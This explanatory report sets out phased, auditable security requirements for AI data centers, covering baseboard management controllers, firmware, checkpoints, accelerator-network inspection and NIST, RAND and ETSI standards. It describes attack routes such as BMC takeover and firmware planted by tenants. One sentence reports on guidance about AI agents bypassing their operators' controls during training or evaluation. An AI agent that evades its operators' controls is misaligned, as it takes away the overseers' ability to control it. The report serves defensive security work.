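# A phased security profile for AI data centers: measurable baselines and how to audit them

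## What a security profile for an AI data center is

An AI data center is a facility that trains AI models or runs them for users. Its security profile is a selection of security requirements, with priorities and targets, worded so that the operator can measure each requirement and an outsider can check the result. In a phased profile, the requirements also have dates when they become binding. Requirements that operators can already meet come first, followed later by most of the defences against the best-equipped states.

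The idea of a security profile for AI data centers is fairly new, because these facilities were long treated as ordinary data centers. New America, a Washington think tank, found that governments had mostly treated them as part of traditional data centers and critical infrastructure, with no separate effort on their cybersecurity. As of July 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still reported a lack of established standards and best practices for securing AI data centers.

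### The facility

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of the facility into four zones, for computing, data storage, access and management.

The servers in the computing zone hold accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so training runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Very fast links connect the accelerators inside a rack, and a second high-speed network connects the racks, so the whole hall works as one machine. A single failed server can therefore halt a training run that takes weeks, and at this scale hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. Operators repeatedly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that they can restart from them.

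Those copies go to the storage zone, along with the training data and the finished models. The access zone is the way in and out. It has a gateway that passes users' requests to the right servers, and separate machines for moving data in bulk.

Administrators work from the management zone, where they configure, update and restart thousands of machines remotely over a management plane of separate networks and controllers. The most important part for what follows is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on each server's motherboard. Administrators can use it to cut and restore the server's power, change its startup settings and install new firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system. The BMC works whether or not the main operating system is running. Anyone who takes it over has control at a lower level than most of the server's security software,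 and reinstalling the operating system does not remove their access.

Power and cooling also have their own industrial control systems. Guo and Tomlinson leave these to a separate effort, along with the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff. A profile for the whole facility has to cover them, because an attacker who stops the cooling also stops the computing.

### What attackers want, and who has to stop them

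The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and a thief would have trouble moving them quietly. The time needed to move them depends on the speed of the connection. One terabyte takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second. Besides the main network, the study lists management networks and covert channels as routes for stolen weights.

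A checkpoint contains the model's weights as they were when the operator saved it, so a late checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model, and many may be in storage. Training data is expensive to collect and can include legally protected material. Limits on network traffic can't stop an engineer from remembering an algorithm and taking it elsewhere, so protecting algorithms depends largely on restricting who knows them.

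Other attackers want to cause damage. They might corrupt the training data or alter the weights so that the model misbehaves later, which IAPS worries about for systems that support the military, industry or critical infrastructure. They might also just want to cause an outage. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centers as increasingly valuable targets for physical attack, now that federal agencies and infrastructure operators are starting to rely on AI tools for daily decisions and emergency management.

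Defending against theft can conflict with defending against outages. The safe response to a suspected theft is often to disconnect machines, which causes the outage a saboteur would want. Disconnecting them is also expensive, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. A profile that covers only the weights would miss this conflict, leaving someone to resolve it during an incident.

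Three parties have duties under a security profile. The operator runs the building and the machines. The model owner has the rights to the weights and the most to lose if they leak. The tenant rents computing capacity or uses a model that runs there. One company can be all three, as when a laboratory trains its own model in its own building, but often they are unrelated. Guo and Tomlinson call the result a three-way "trust dilemma," in which tenants want their data kept private from the others, model owners want their weights safe from theft and tampering, and operators have to protect the machines from malicious code a tenant may bring in. A tenant who rents whole servers, without the operator's software in between, may be able to attack the firmware directly.

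Only the operator can secure the BMC, but the model owner suffers most if the operator does not. Similarly, IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm a breach does to competitors or national security. It also singles out as urgent the weaknesses for which several vendors and providers share responsibility. Each requirement in a profile should therefore name the party that has to meet it, which wording such as "Access shall be restricted" does not do.

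### Control, baseline, overlay, profile

A control is a single safeguard, technical or organizational. For example, a control for the BMC might require administrators to log in only through one guarded gateway, using personal accounts and a second factor such as a hardware key.

A baseline is the set of controls that every facility in a given class must have. NIST keeps a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) the institute selects three security baselines from it for US federal systems, for low, moderate and high impact. Impact means the harm that would follow if the system's security failed. The low baseline has 149 entries in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party listing, and the high one has 370 by the count of myctrl.tools. The glossary entry for NIST's *control baseline* describes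 such a set as a starting point, to be adapted afterwards. (The same entry records an older and quite different use of "baseline", for the hardware, software and documents of a system at a given moment. Engineers still use the word that way, and it causes confusion in meetings.)

The catalogue's control AC-17, "Remote Access", is in all three baselines, so even an agency that follows the lowest one has to address remote access. It is less clear whether this covers the BMC, because an administrator who logs in from the building's own management network may not count as remote.

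An overlay settles questions like this for one kind of system. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, a community with a shared interest can use one to add, modify or eliminate controls, interpret them for a particular technology, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for AI data centers could state that every login to a BMC counts as remote access, wherever the administrator is, and require operators to keep the login records for 90 days. NIST's *overlay* glossary entry also allows an overlay to be less stringent than the baseline, which matters where a safeguard meant for office computers would slow down a training run.

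Overlays exist for related systems. In May 2026, NIST (2026) published one for high-performance computing (supercomputers), from which AI data centers took much of their design. It starts from the moderate baseline and adjusts 60 controls.

Adapting a baseline is called tailoring, which NIST says includes choosing compensating controls, or substitutes for required safeguards that an operator cannot apply. For example, some older servers may have BMCs that don't support a second factor. Requiring the second factor at a gateway is a reasonable substitute if the BMCs can be reached only through that gateway.

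A profile is the full selection of requirements for one kind of facility, with priorities and targets. For the BMC requirement, it would make the operator responsible, place the requirement among the first to become mandatory, apply it to every server in the building, and set a start date. The word also has a narrower official use. NIST has been drafting a "Cyber AI Profile" that applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing cyber risk, to AI.

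The terms "overlay" and "profile" are close in meaning. One of NIST's definitions describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls for a given environment, which is nearly a profile, and the Foundation for American Innovation recommends "an overlay or profile approach" until a standard for AI data centers exists. The useful difference is that an overlay lists changes to another document, whereas a profile on its own should tell an operator everything that applies and what to do first.

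### Levels and phases

A security level describes how strong an attacker the facility should be able to stop. The research organization RAND uses a scale from SL1 to SL5. NIST's low, moderate and high levels are instead based on how much damage a breach would cause, and do not specify an attacker. A phase is a dated stage of a profile, together with the requirements that become binding during that stage.

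Phases and security levels are easy to confuse because later phases often require higher levels. IAPS proposes developing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and moving to levels sufficient against sophisticated nation-state attackers. This order is generally sensible, because guarding against exotic attacks does little good while former employees can still log in.

But the order doesn't work for new buildings, because, as IAPS itself points out, security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset than to retrofit. For example, the later phases might require shielded rooms to keep anyone outside from picking up the hardware's electromagnetic signals. Only a very capable attacker would try to do that, so the shielding belongs to a high level. For a hall that hasn't been built yet, it probably also belongs in the first phase, because adding it after the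 racks are installed might mean emptying the hall. An existing building could get a later date for the same requirement.

Customers can also overestimate an operator's security if they confuse the phase it has completed with the attackers it can withstand. An operator can meet every first-phase requirement on time, with clean audits, and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. For example, the second factor on the BMC login is a good defence against a criminal with a stolen password, but it doesn't protect against BMC firmware that was altered before delivery.

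### Measurable and auditable

A requirement is measurable if two people with the same records would reach the same answer. This usually takes something to count, a threshold and a time period. A requirement is auditable if someone who does not work for the operator can obtain evidence that the answer is true, and the operator could not have fabricated that evidence the day before the audit.

A requirement can be measurable or auditable without being both. "The operator has a written policy on administrator access" is easy to audit, because the auditor can ask for the document, but it measures almost nothing. The share of administrators who passed a security course is measurable, but an outsider can't check it if the operator throws away the course records.

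Whether an inspector can check a control depends largely on how it is worded. One item in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for video surveillance and access logs at computing facilities, with 90 days' retention. An inspector can pick a door and a day last month and ask to see the recording. The item before it calls for badge and biometric systems, guards and surveillance to control access. An operator with one guard and one camera on the front door could argue that it complies.

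The requirement "The operator shall adequately protect access to management controllers" fails both tests, because "adequately" can't be measured and no record could show whether the operator had complied. A BMC requirement that passes both is "Each week the operator tries to reach every BMC in its hardware inventory from a tenant's server and from the office network, gets no answer from any of them, and keeps the raw results for 90 days." The auditor can read the results, and can also pick a week and repeat the test.

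The second sentence still has gaps. The test skips any BMC missing from the inventory, so the auditor would have to compare the inventory with purchase records or count servers in a few racks. The test also covers only two routes to the BMC and leaves out the firmware. A weekly test could also miss a route that someone opens on Monday and closes on Thursday. Guo and Tomlinson raise this last problem for audits in general. Traditional audits take a snapshot, but the data and models in these facilities change constantly, so they want automated, real-time logging that does not slow the computing down. How much of this logging is practical on a large cluster is an open question.

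### The US request of July 2025

The best-known official call for such standards is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. It recommends that the government "create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" (archived at AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan assigns the lead to the Department of Defense, the intelligence community, the National Security Council, and NIST, including its AI center, CAISI. They are to work with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers.

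CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The request is a single bullet point with no deadline and no method for auditing the result. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary from the body that coordinates US standards work, lists it under "Data center security", but the plan itself uses the narrower heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". The plan explains that AI will probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data, and that the data centers where such models run must be "resistant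 to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The request does not clearly cover a commercial facility that trains a frontier model and never touches government data.

Guo and Tomlinson cite the request and read it more broadly, as covering data centers that train models as well as those that run them. IAPS also wanted a broad standard, written by NIST's Computer Security Division, that governments could use in procurement and export rules and companies could show to insurers and customers. But by law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems expressly approve. A standard from NIST alone could therefore suit commercial operators but not apply to the military and intelligence data centers named in the plan's heading.

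## What existing standards miss in an AI data center

Two groups have compared existing security standards with how AI data centers work. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation looked at sites that train frontier models. In July, Guo and Tomlinson did the same for NIST and also covered sites that run models for users. Neither group wants to discard the existing standards. Both found problems in some of the same areas, especially firmware and the controllers that manage the servers.

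### Six gaps at a training site

The Foundation for American Innovation chose about the simplest case available, a facility with one owner and one tenant that only trains frontier models. It tried not to assume any particular maker's chips. It warned that the problems multiply with other kinds of hardware, other forms of ownership, and inference (running a finished model for users).

It then checked this facility against some of the most widely used standards. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) lists the results a security program should achieve, and SP 800-53 is the control catalogue described earlier. SP 800-171 is for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's controls. The survey also included NIST's AI Risk Management Framework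 and the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

According to the foundation, these standards work well in the settings their authors had in mind, and many of their controls are still essential at a training site. But nobody designed them for AI training, and the foundation found six gaps:

- Network traffic. Ordinary defences concentrate on the perimeter, where traffic enters and leaves. In a training cluster the extremely heavy traffic is internal, between machines, where ordinary inspection and segmentation are less useful.
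- The management plane. An attacker who takes over the BMCs, or the software that assigns work to the servers, can spread from there across the whole cluster.
- Hardware, firmware and suppliers. Accelerators, network cards and switches all run firmware that the operator has to trust. Few companies make this equipment, so buyers have little leverage to demand better security.
- Checkpoints. Existing standards do too little to restrict access to checkpoint systems or protect their integrity.
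- Detection and response. Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up with the traffic, and every containment decision has a cost in lost computing time.
- Physical attacks. A state might go after the power and cooling controls, or pick up the hardware's electromagnetic signals. Outside classified sites, data center standards rarely ask for enough protection against the second.

The foundation got this list by surveying documents, so it shows where the controls don't fit. It doesn't show how often attackers take advantage.

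The checkpoint gap looks much easier to close than the supplier gap because it is largely a matter of definition. SP 800-53 already has controls for access and integrity, but someone has to decide that checkpoints, which can look like temporary files, deserve the same protection as the finished model. The foundation advises operators to define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and to treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. An operator could do most of that this year. The supplier gap is harder to close because revising a standard does not increase the number of chip makers.

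Without a common standard, laboratories and operators either treat their buildings as ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls. Improvised controls might be very good, but outsiders have nothing to compare them with. Until a dedicated standard exists, the foundation recommends starting from the SP 800-53B high-impact baseline and recording every place where the accelerator and management networks need a compensating control.

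It also wants a shared vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft, checkpoint tampering and sabotage of a training run, with a response plan for each. NIST has since started work on AI incidents. Its first product, issued with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is a set of ten voluntary practices for a different problem, AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). NIST's planned update to its general incident guidance is closer to what the foundation wants. MeriTalk reports that related guidance would cover incidents involving training data, models, supporting infrastructure and the supply chain.

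### From supercomputers to AI data centers

NIST's work on AI data centers builds on its work on supercomputers. The four zones that Guo and Tomlinson use come from NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223, 2024), which covers high-performance computing systems in general. SP 800-234 is the overlay for these systems. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, lists what changes when such systems train and serve AI models, and they intend it as groundwork for later guidelines.

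Some of the changes have no obvious bearing on security, such as the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips use to save time and power. But while a supercomputer's access zone mainly serves researchers and administrators who have accounts, an AI data center's access zone also takes requests from outside applications, fetches outside data (sometimes in real time) and may share data with other parties. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that this access zone faces greater threats and that the management zone has to do more monitoring as a result. Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's accelerators also differ in design and need different software, so a requirement that names one maker's security feature won't fit a data center that uses chips from several makers.

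Several of the threats on their list don't involve breaking in. In a distillation attack, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. The attacker never accesses the weights, so protecting the storage zone doesn't help. The foundation's analysis doesn't address this threat because it covers only training sites, which don't serve users.

Silent data corruption is another example. A defective chip that passed its factory tests gets a calculation wrong and reports no error. These accidental errors could give a saboteur cover, because an operator who finds a damaged model has to work out whether a person or a bad chip damaged it. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because these programs act on their own from inside the facility.

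Most of the measures Guo and Tomlinson propose are familiar. They recommend that operators log users' requests and the model's answers, screen prompts before they reach the model, and monitor who uses which data and models. They also recommend zero trust, which gives no user or device access merely because it is already inside the network. Servers should have a hardware root of trust, a component that checks software before it runs and that attackers can't easily alter. A person should approve a model before it goes into production. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend confidential computing, which keeps data inside a protected area of the hardware while the chip processes it.

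None of these measures has a threshold. Guo and Tomlinson ask for strong monitoring, for example, but don't specify how long an operator should keep the logs or how quickly it should act on an alert. They also mention that some high-security data centers could limit the speed of their gateways, but don't say what the limit should be. Leaving out thresholds is reasonable in a threat analysis, but an auditor needs them to decide whether a facility passes.

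The draft's scope causes a second problem. The draft lists backdoored hardware and malicious employees as threats, but it leaves the supply chain and staff to a separate effort, so it contains no measures for choosing suppliers or vetting staff.

The draft's measures are also mostly about operators, even though it describes security as a responsibility that operators, tenants and model owners share. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points this out and tells companies to raise it in their comments.

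Comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on September 25, 2026, and no revised version appears to have been published by early October. This is unsurprising, since the supercomputer overlay took a year to go from first public draft to final text. At that pace, the final SP 800-239 would be published in the summer of 2027. It would still be an analysis, and the guidelines would come later.

### How an overlay is made

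The foundation wants an overlay or profile for AI data centers, and Guo and Tomlinson plan to draw on the supercomputer overlay in developing guidelines. The supercomputer overlay is therefore the best available example of what developing one for AI data centers involves.

Seventeen authors from NIST, the Department of Defense, NASA, national laboratories and universities published the first draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) in May 2025. They took the 287 controls of the moderate baseline and added one more, a limit on how many sessions a user can have open at once. They then considered how each of the 288 controls would work on a supercomputer. For 60 of them, they wrote guidance on how to apply the control, a discussion of the difficulties, or both, covering either the whole machine or particular zones. The other 228 apply as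 they stand. NIST's final version also has additions for 60 controls.

The inactivity control, AC-2(5), illustrates why a control may need adjusting. The catalogue version requires users to log out after a period of inactivity that the organization chooses. This does little harm in an office, but a researcher using a supercomputer may be idle because one group of machines is waiting for another to finish, and an automatic logout could leave the whole job hanging.

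Guo and colleagues therefore treat the zones differently. In the access zone, operators can still log out idle users if their jobs keep running, and Guo and colleagues name tools that make this possible. In the computing zone, users with running jobs stay logged in until the jobs finish. The management zone has no exception, so idle administrators should still be logged out. The overlay leaves the number of idle minutes before logout to each organization's policy.

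An AI data center can't simply adopt this overlay, even though the machines are similar, because some of the adjustments depend on assumptions about scientific work that don't hold for AI. For example, the draft doesn't require operators to back up everything, partly because intermediate results change often and "have little innate value". That fairly describes a half-finished climate simulation, but the intermediate results of AI training include checkpoints, which are valuable.

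Logging has a similar problem. Recording everything can slow a supercomputer down, so the draft by Guo and colleagues gives logging priority to the management zone, then the access zone, with the storage and computing zones last. An AI data center keeps its weights in the storage zone. An operator with limited logging capacity who followed that order would have detailed records of administrator logins but much thinner records of who read the checkpoints. The draft tells operators to weigh the risks, so it doesn't force this outcome, but an overlay for AI should probably move checkpoint storage to the top.

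Patching involves a harder trade-off. The draft allows special handling when a long job would run past the deadline for installing a patch, because a restart interrupts the job. But a training run can last for weeks or months, and an operator that waits for it to finish may be exposed to a published vulnerability for all that time. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen steeply since 2018. Restarting from a checkpoint reduces the work lost to an interruption, so an AI overlay could set a maximum delay and require operators to patch at a checkpoint when the time is up.

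The foundation would start from the high baseline, which has 83 more controls than the moderate one. The extra controls in myctrl.tools' listing include monitoring accounts for atypical use, which seems worth having where one account might be able to read the weights. Since an overlay can add or relax controls, either baseline could lead to the same list. The choice determines whether the overlay's writers have to justify each control they add to moderate or each one they drop from high. For buildings that hold frontier models, starting from high seems better, because a missing safeguard is easy to overlook, while people soon complain about an unnecessary one.

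### Management controllers and firmware

Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers. Besides BMCs, they name startup software, network cards, accelerators and storage controllers.

According to an analysis by Nvidia, some BMCs leak passwords or keys through side effects such as timing. Others have insecure programming interfaces that give an attacker full remote access, or memory errors that an attacker can exploit. From the BMC, the attacker can move on to the server itself.

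UEFI, the software that starts a server, runs with the highest privileges on the motherboard. An attacker can hide code in a special partition of the hard drive or in a flash chip on the motherboard. Replacing the drive removes code hidden there but not code on the flash chip. Guo and Tomlinson describe how an attacker can get the necessary access by taking over the BMC or renting the whole server.

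The second is awkward for cloud companies because the attacker is a paying customer. A tenant could rent a server for a week, plant code in its flash chip and return the server. If the operator wipes the drives but doesn't check the firmware before renting the server to a laboratory, the first tenant may still have a way in. The foundation's single-tenant training site avoids this problem, but a supplier could still send it a server with altered firmware.

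If the operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what remains. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research showing that a Rowhammer attack on a GPU could badly reduce a model's accuracy. Such an attack accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

The draft covers remedies in less detail than threats. A hardware root of trust helps against altered startup software, but the section on solutions doesn't mention BMCs or call for clearing accelerator memory. Other documents partly fill these gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management plane as "Tier-0", a label for systems that control everything else. It also recommends isolating the management networks, hardening the routes to the BMCs, vetting firmware suppliers and setting rules for firmware updates.

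The supercomputer overlay has two useful controls here. Guo and colleagues require operators to clear users' data from an accelerator before reassigning it. They also call for an approved route into the management zone, such as a guarded gateway, that doesn't overlap with ordinary users' routes. The European standards body ETSI has also asked for isolation between users of shared accelerators, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

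In the overlay, Guo and colleagues suggest that where many nodes are identical, scanning one for vulnerabilities may be enough. This works for finding a missing patch, because all of the nodes will be missing it. The shortcut would be risky for firmware, because it won't find the one server whose firmware somebody altered. Finding that server requires checking every machine, and attestation is the main candidate for doing this.

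### Inspecting traffic inside the cluster

Network segmentation is the clearest example of a standard security practice that fits AI data centers poorly. Security teams routinely divide a network into segments and put a firewall or similar device between them. The device checks traffic against a set of rules and blocks whatever they forbid, which makes it harder for an attacker who breaks into one segment to reach the next.

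SP 800-53 covers this in AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", a control in both the moderate and high baselines. It requires operators to control how information moves within a system and between connected systems. AC-4 doesn't specify a firewall, but a firewall is an obvious way to comply in an ordinary building.

An accelerator network has no good place for a firewall. During training, the accelerators exchange results constantly. Guo and Tomlinson describe the traffic as sudden bursts and congestion across tens of thousands of accelerators. The whole group has to wait for the slowest exchange, so a short delay at one firewall could hold up every accelerator. A firewall also needs a boundary to guard, but every machine in a training job is supposed to exchange data with the others.

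The amount of traffic makes this worse. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. At full load they would send four million gigabits per second, and inspecting all of it would take 4,000 firewalls that could each handle 1,000 gigabits per second.

Software on the servers can't easily do the job instead. These networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory without involving the operating system. This is much of why the network is fast, but it also means the data bypasses security software running in the operating system.

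Even a firewall that could keep up would have trouble detecting a thief copying weights from one server to another, because normal traffic in a training cluster consists largely of model weights and updates to them. The Foundation for American Innovation says that points for inspection and enforcement "simply don't exist" in accelerator networks.

Guo and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem on supercomputers. Their guidance for AC-4 suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic so that the original isn't delayed. This is sensible for large transfers through the access zone. Inside an accelerator network, it also avoids the delay, but the operator still has to carry and inspect all the copies. It also can't block anything, because the data has already arrived by the time an alarm sounds. At 400 gigabits per second, a terabyte takes 20 seconds to transfer.

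The draft overlay leaves this problem unsolved. Its guidance on monitoring says that internal networks may need "special consideration". It says that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet, and accepts private networks with no route to the outside as a substitute. It adds no guidance to SC-7, the control on boundary protection.

Starting from the high baseline makes the problem slightly worse because it adds AC-4(4), a control on the flow of encrypted information that neither lower baseline includes. If hardware improves enough for operators to encrypt accelerator traffic, encryption will protect the traffic from eavesdroppers but also hide it from the operators' own inspection devices. Whoever writes an overlay would have to decide whether encryption or inspection matters more on this network, and encryption is probably the better choice.

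Guo and Tomlinson suggest watching the pattern of communication between processes. This is more promising than reading the contents, because a record of which machines exchanged data, when, and how much is far smaller than the data itself. A server that starts sending data to a machine outside its job should stand out. But they don't explain how to collect these records on an accelerator network without slowing it down. The method would also miss a thief who stayed within the job's normal connections.

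An overlay for AI data centers could therefore exempt traffic within a training job from inspection and require a combination of compensating controls around it. The accelerator network would have no route to the internet or the office network. Only machines assigned to the same job could exchange data with one another. All data leaving the cluster would pass through a few transfer machines that inspect it and limit the transfer rate. An auditor could test each control, for example by trying to reach an outside address from a compute server, or by timing a large file sent through a transfer machine.

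This arrangement depends on the cluster being in one place. Companies have started to train single models across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which has linked its data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables. Traffic between accelerators then leaves the building, and someone along the route might intercept or alter it. A private network inside a locked hall is a fair substitute for encryption, but a cable hundreds of miles long is much harder to guard. A profile should therefore require encryption between sites, even if it doesn't require it within them.

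Sharing a cluster among several tenants causes a similar difficulty, because the separation between their jobs becomes a security boundary and the operator has to show that it holds. Guo and colleagues did not attempt this, but they suggest that a supercomputer with several tenants may need its own overlay.

### NIST's priorities for AI security

Neither gap analysis gives an operator much help deciding what order to do things in. NIST tries to provide that help in its Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596. It released a preliminary draft on December 16, 2025, with comments due by January 30, 2026, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft.

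The profile covers each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework from three angles: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome. These priorities give organizations an order in which to plan their work, which neither SP 800-239 nor the foundation's list of gaps provides.

Unlike a phase, a priority has no date, and it applies to an outcome that organizations can reach in different ways. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* quotes one of the considerations, which is to keep protected and regularly tested backups of critical AI assets. This is good advice, but each backup of the weights is also another copy that someone could steal. A phased profile would need to specify which assets are critical, how often the operator must test the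 backups, and who may read them.

The Cyber AI Profile is also nonbinding and written for any organization that uses AI, not only for data center operators. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that NIST deliberately avoided a narrow definition of AI. The same priorities therefore apply to a bank with a customer-service chatbot and to a laboratory training a frontier model, although the laboratory has much stronger reasons to worry about its BMCs.

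NIST is working on more specific documents called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). These use SP 800-53 controls, which would make them easier to combine with the supercomputer overlay. But Mondaq describes them as organized by use, such as adapting generative AI, fine-tuning predictive AI and using AI agents. The bank could follow one of them to secure its chatbot, but it would still depend on the data center's operator to secure the servers underneath, and these use cases don't cover how to do that.

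## Minimum controls written so that they can be tested

The baseline controls in a 2026 AI security guide from RAND and a 2026 technical specification from ETSI, the European standards body, are concrete enough to be candidates for the first phase of a profile. Neither covers the whole facility, and an auditor could test only some of their requirements as written.

### RAND's baseline controls

Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* for developers, security experts and policy professionals. It covers AI systems of any type, including image classifiers as well as chatbots, and comes with a tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers. They say it isn't meant to replace compliance frameworks, so it's a little unfair to judge it as one. But it is one of the few public lists, for people with AI hardware, of what every system should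 have.

The guide covers the design, development, deployment and operation of an AI system. Most of the material relevant to data centers is in the design phase, which has separate tables for algorithms, computing, data and people. Each control has an identifier and a sentence on why it matters. A longer list of lifecycle controls adds to the baseline and adapts the safeguards to each phase.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by how much they could reduce risk. It estimates this using a weighted sum of threats published by the software security group OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). RAND calls the result a starting point, because organizations face different threats.

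A sum like this tends to favour controls that address many threats. RAND's extended tables for the operation phase list regular monitoring of a model's interface against more than a dozen threats. They list a software interface that prevents people from copying the model weights against only three, all versions of model theft. How much this affects the ranking depends on the weights used in the sum, but the baseline for operation includes the monitoring and not the copying safeguard. A data center that holds frontier models needs the copying safeguard at least as much as the monitoring.

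The operation tables list threats to models and applications, such as prompt injection and broken authentication, but none that are specifically about firmware. This may be why RAND's baselines for design and operation don't mention firmware.

They do better on the other subjects. For access, RAND asks for role-based permissions and a second authentication factor for all cloud data. For storage, it asks operators to encrypt data and limit who can reach it. It also asks them to send logs to a backup store that nobody can alter. The controls on physical entry are the most detailed and include badges, guards, cameras, a second factor for critical areas, and tracking and destruction of retired hardware.

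### ETSI's specification

ETSI TS 104 033, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), is for people who design AI computing platforms, meaning the servers, accelerators and software that host AI applications. Its requirements are therefore mostly about the platform itself, with little about the building or the staff.

The first half of the main clause sets out baseline requirements for access, integrity, data protection, auditing, incident response and resilience. The second half describes seven services the platform offers users, such as separating tenants on shared accelerators and restarting an interrupted training run. An annex adds requirements from ETSI's standard for internet-connected consumer devices.

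The committee derived the seven services from a threat analysis and didn't rank its requirements. The closest it came to a ranking was its choice between "shall", which marks a requirement in ETSI documents, and "should", which marks a recommendation. All the baseline items on detecting and responding to attacks use "should", so a platform with no intrusion detection could still meet every "shall" in that half. Help Net Security quotes the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, describing the requirements as "concrete and actionable", which is true of some of the access rules but not of the items on detection and response.

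In one place, ETSI says the encryption service "should" satisfy a list of requirements, but an item on that list says it "shall not" be possible for one tenant to access another's content. This makes it hard to tell whether the item is mandatory.

ETSI prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine, and requires manufacturers' debug ports to be off once the machine leaves the factory. For firmware, it requires secure boot, in which a server checks its startup software before running it. For updates, it relies entirely on the annex about consumer devices. The platform has to keep stored models and datasets confidential and back up its configuration. Logs have to record events about AI assets, but ETSI gives no retention period and only recommends protecting the records against alteration. Its rules on physical access cover only the ports on the machine, so an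 auditor checking who entered the hall would have to use RAND's list.

ETSI also suggests using the BMC as the recovery system after an attack. That is a bad choice if the attacker got in through the BMC, so operators who follow the suggestion have more reason to isolate and check these controllers.

### What an auditor could test today

The table sorts 11 requirements from the two lists. The third column gives a possible test, or whatever is missing.

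| Requirement | Testable as written? | Test, or missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Camera recordings and access logs kept for 90 days (RAND) | Yes | Pick a door and a day, and ask for both |
| Second factor for all access to cloud data (RAND) | Yes | Try to log in with only a password |
| Log backups that nobody can alter (RAND) | Yes | Try to delete a test record as an administrator |
| No remote access to root accounts (ETSI) | Yes | Try to log in as root from another machine |
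| No working debug ports after manufacture (ETSI) | Yes | Connect a probe to a few servers |
| Secure boot (ETSI) | Yes | Try to start a spare server with altered software |
| Badge and biometric systems, guards and surveillance (RAND) | No | Which doors, and at what hours |
| Firewall that scans all requests and responses (RAND) | No | Which network |
| Confidentiality of stored models and datasets (ETSI) | No | Which copies, and what counts as protection |
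| Timely detection of intrusions (ETSI) | No | A time limit, and "shall" instead of "should" |
| Recovery of a training run to the point where it failed (ETSI) | No | How much lost work is acceptable |

Most of the testable requirements forbid something that an auditor can attempt. The others tend to name a tool or a desired result. RAND's firewall, for example, makes sense at the gateway for users' requests, but on the accelerator network it would run into the inspection problem described earlier. ETSI's recovery rule is almost too strict, because operators restart from checkpoints and always lose the work done since the last one. They could meet a limit of 30 minutes of lost training, and an auditor could test it.

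Even the rule on root accounts needs some interpretation, because ETSI doesn't say whether logging in to a baseboard management controller (BMC) counts as root access. If it does, the rule bans the normal way of running a large cluster.

A requirement can also be easy to test without being very important. Disabling a debug port is sensible, but an attacker needs physical access to the machine to use one. The testable rows leave out management networks, checkpoints and firmware updates, where the gap analyses found some of the worst problems.

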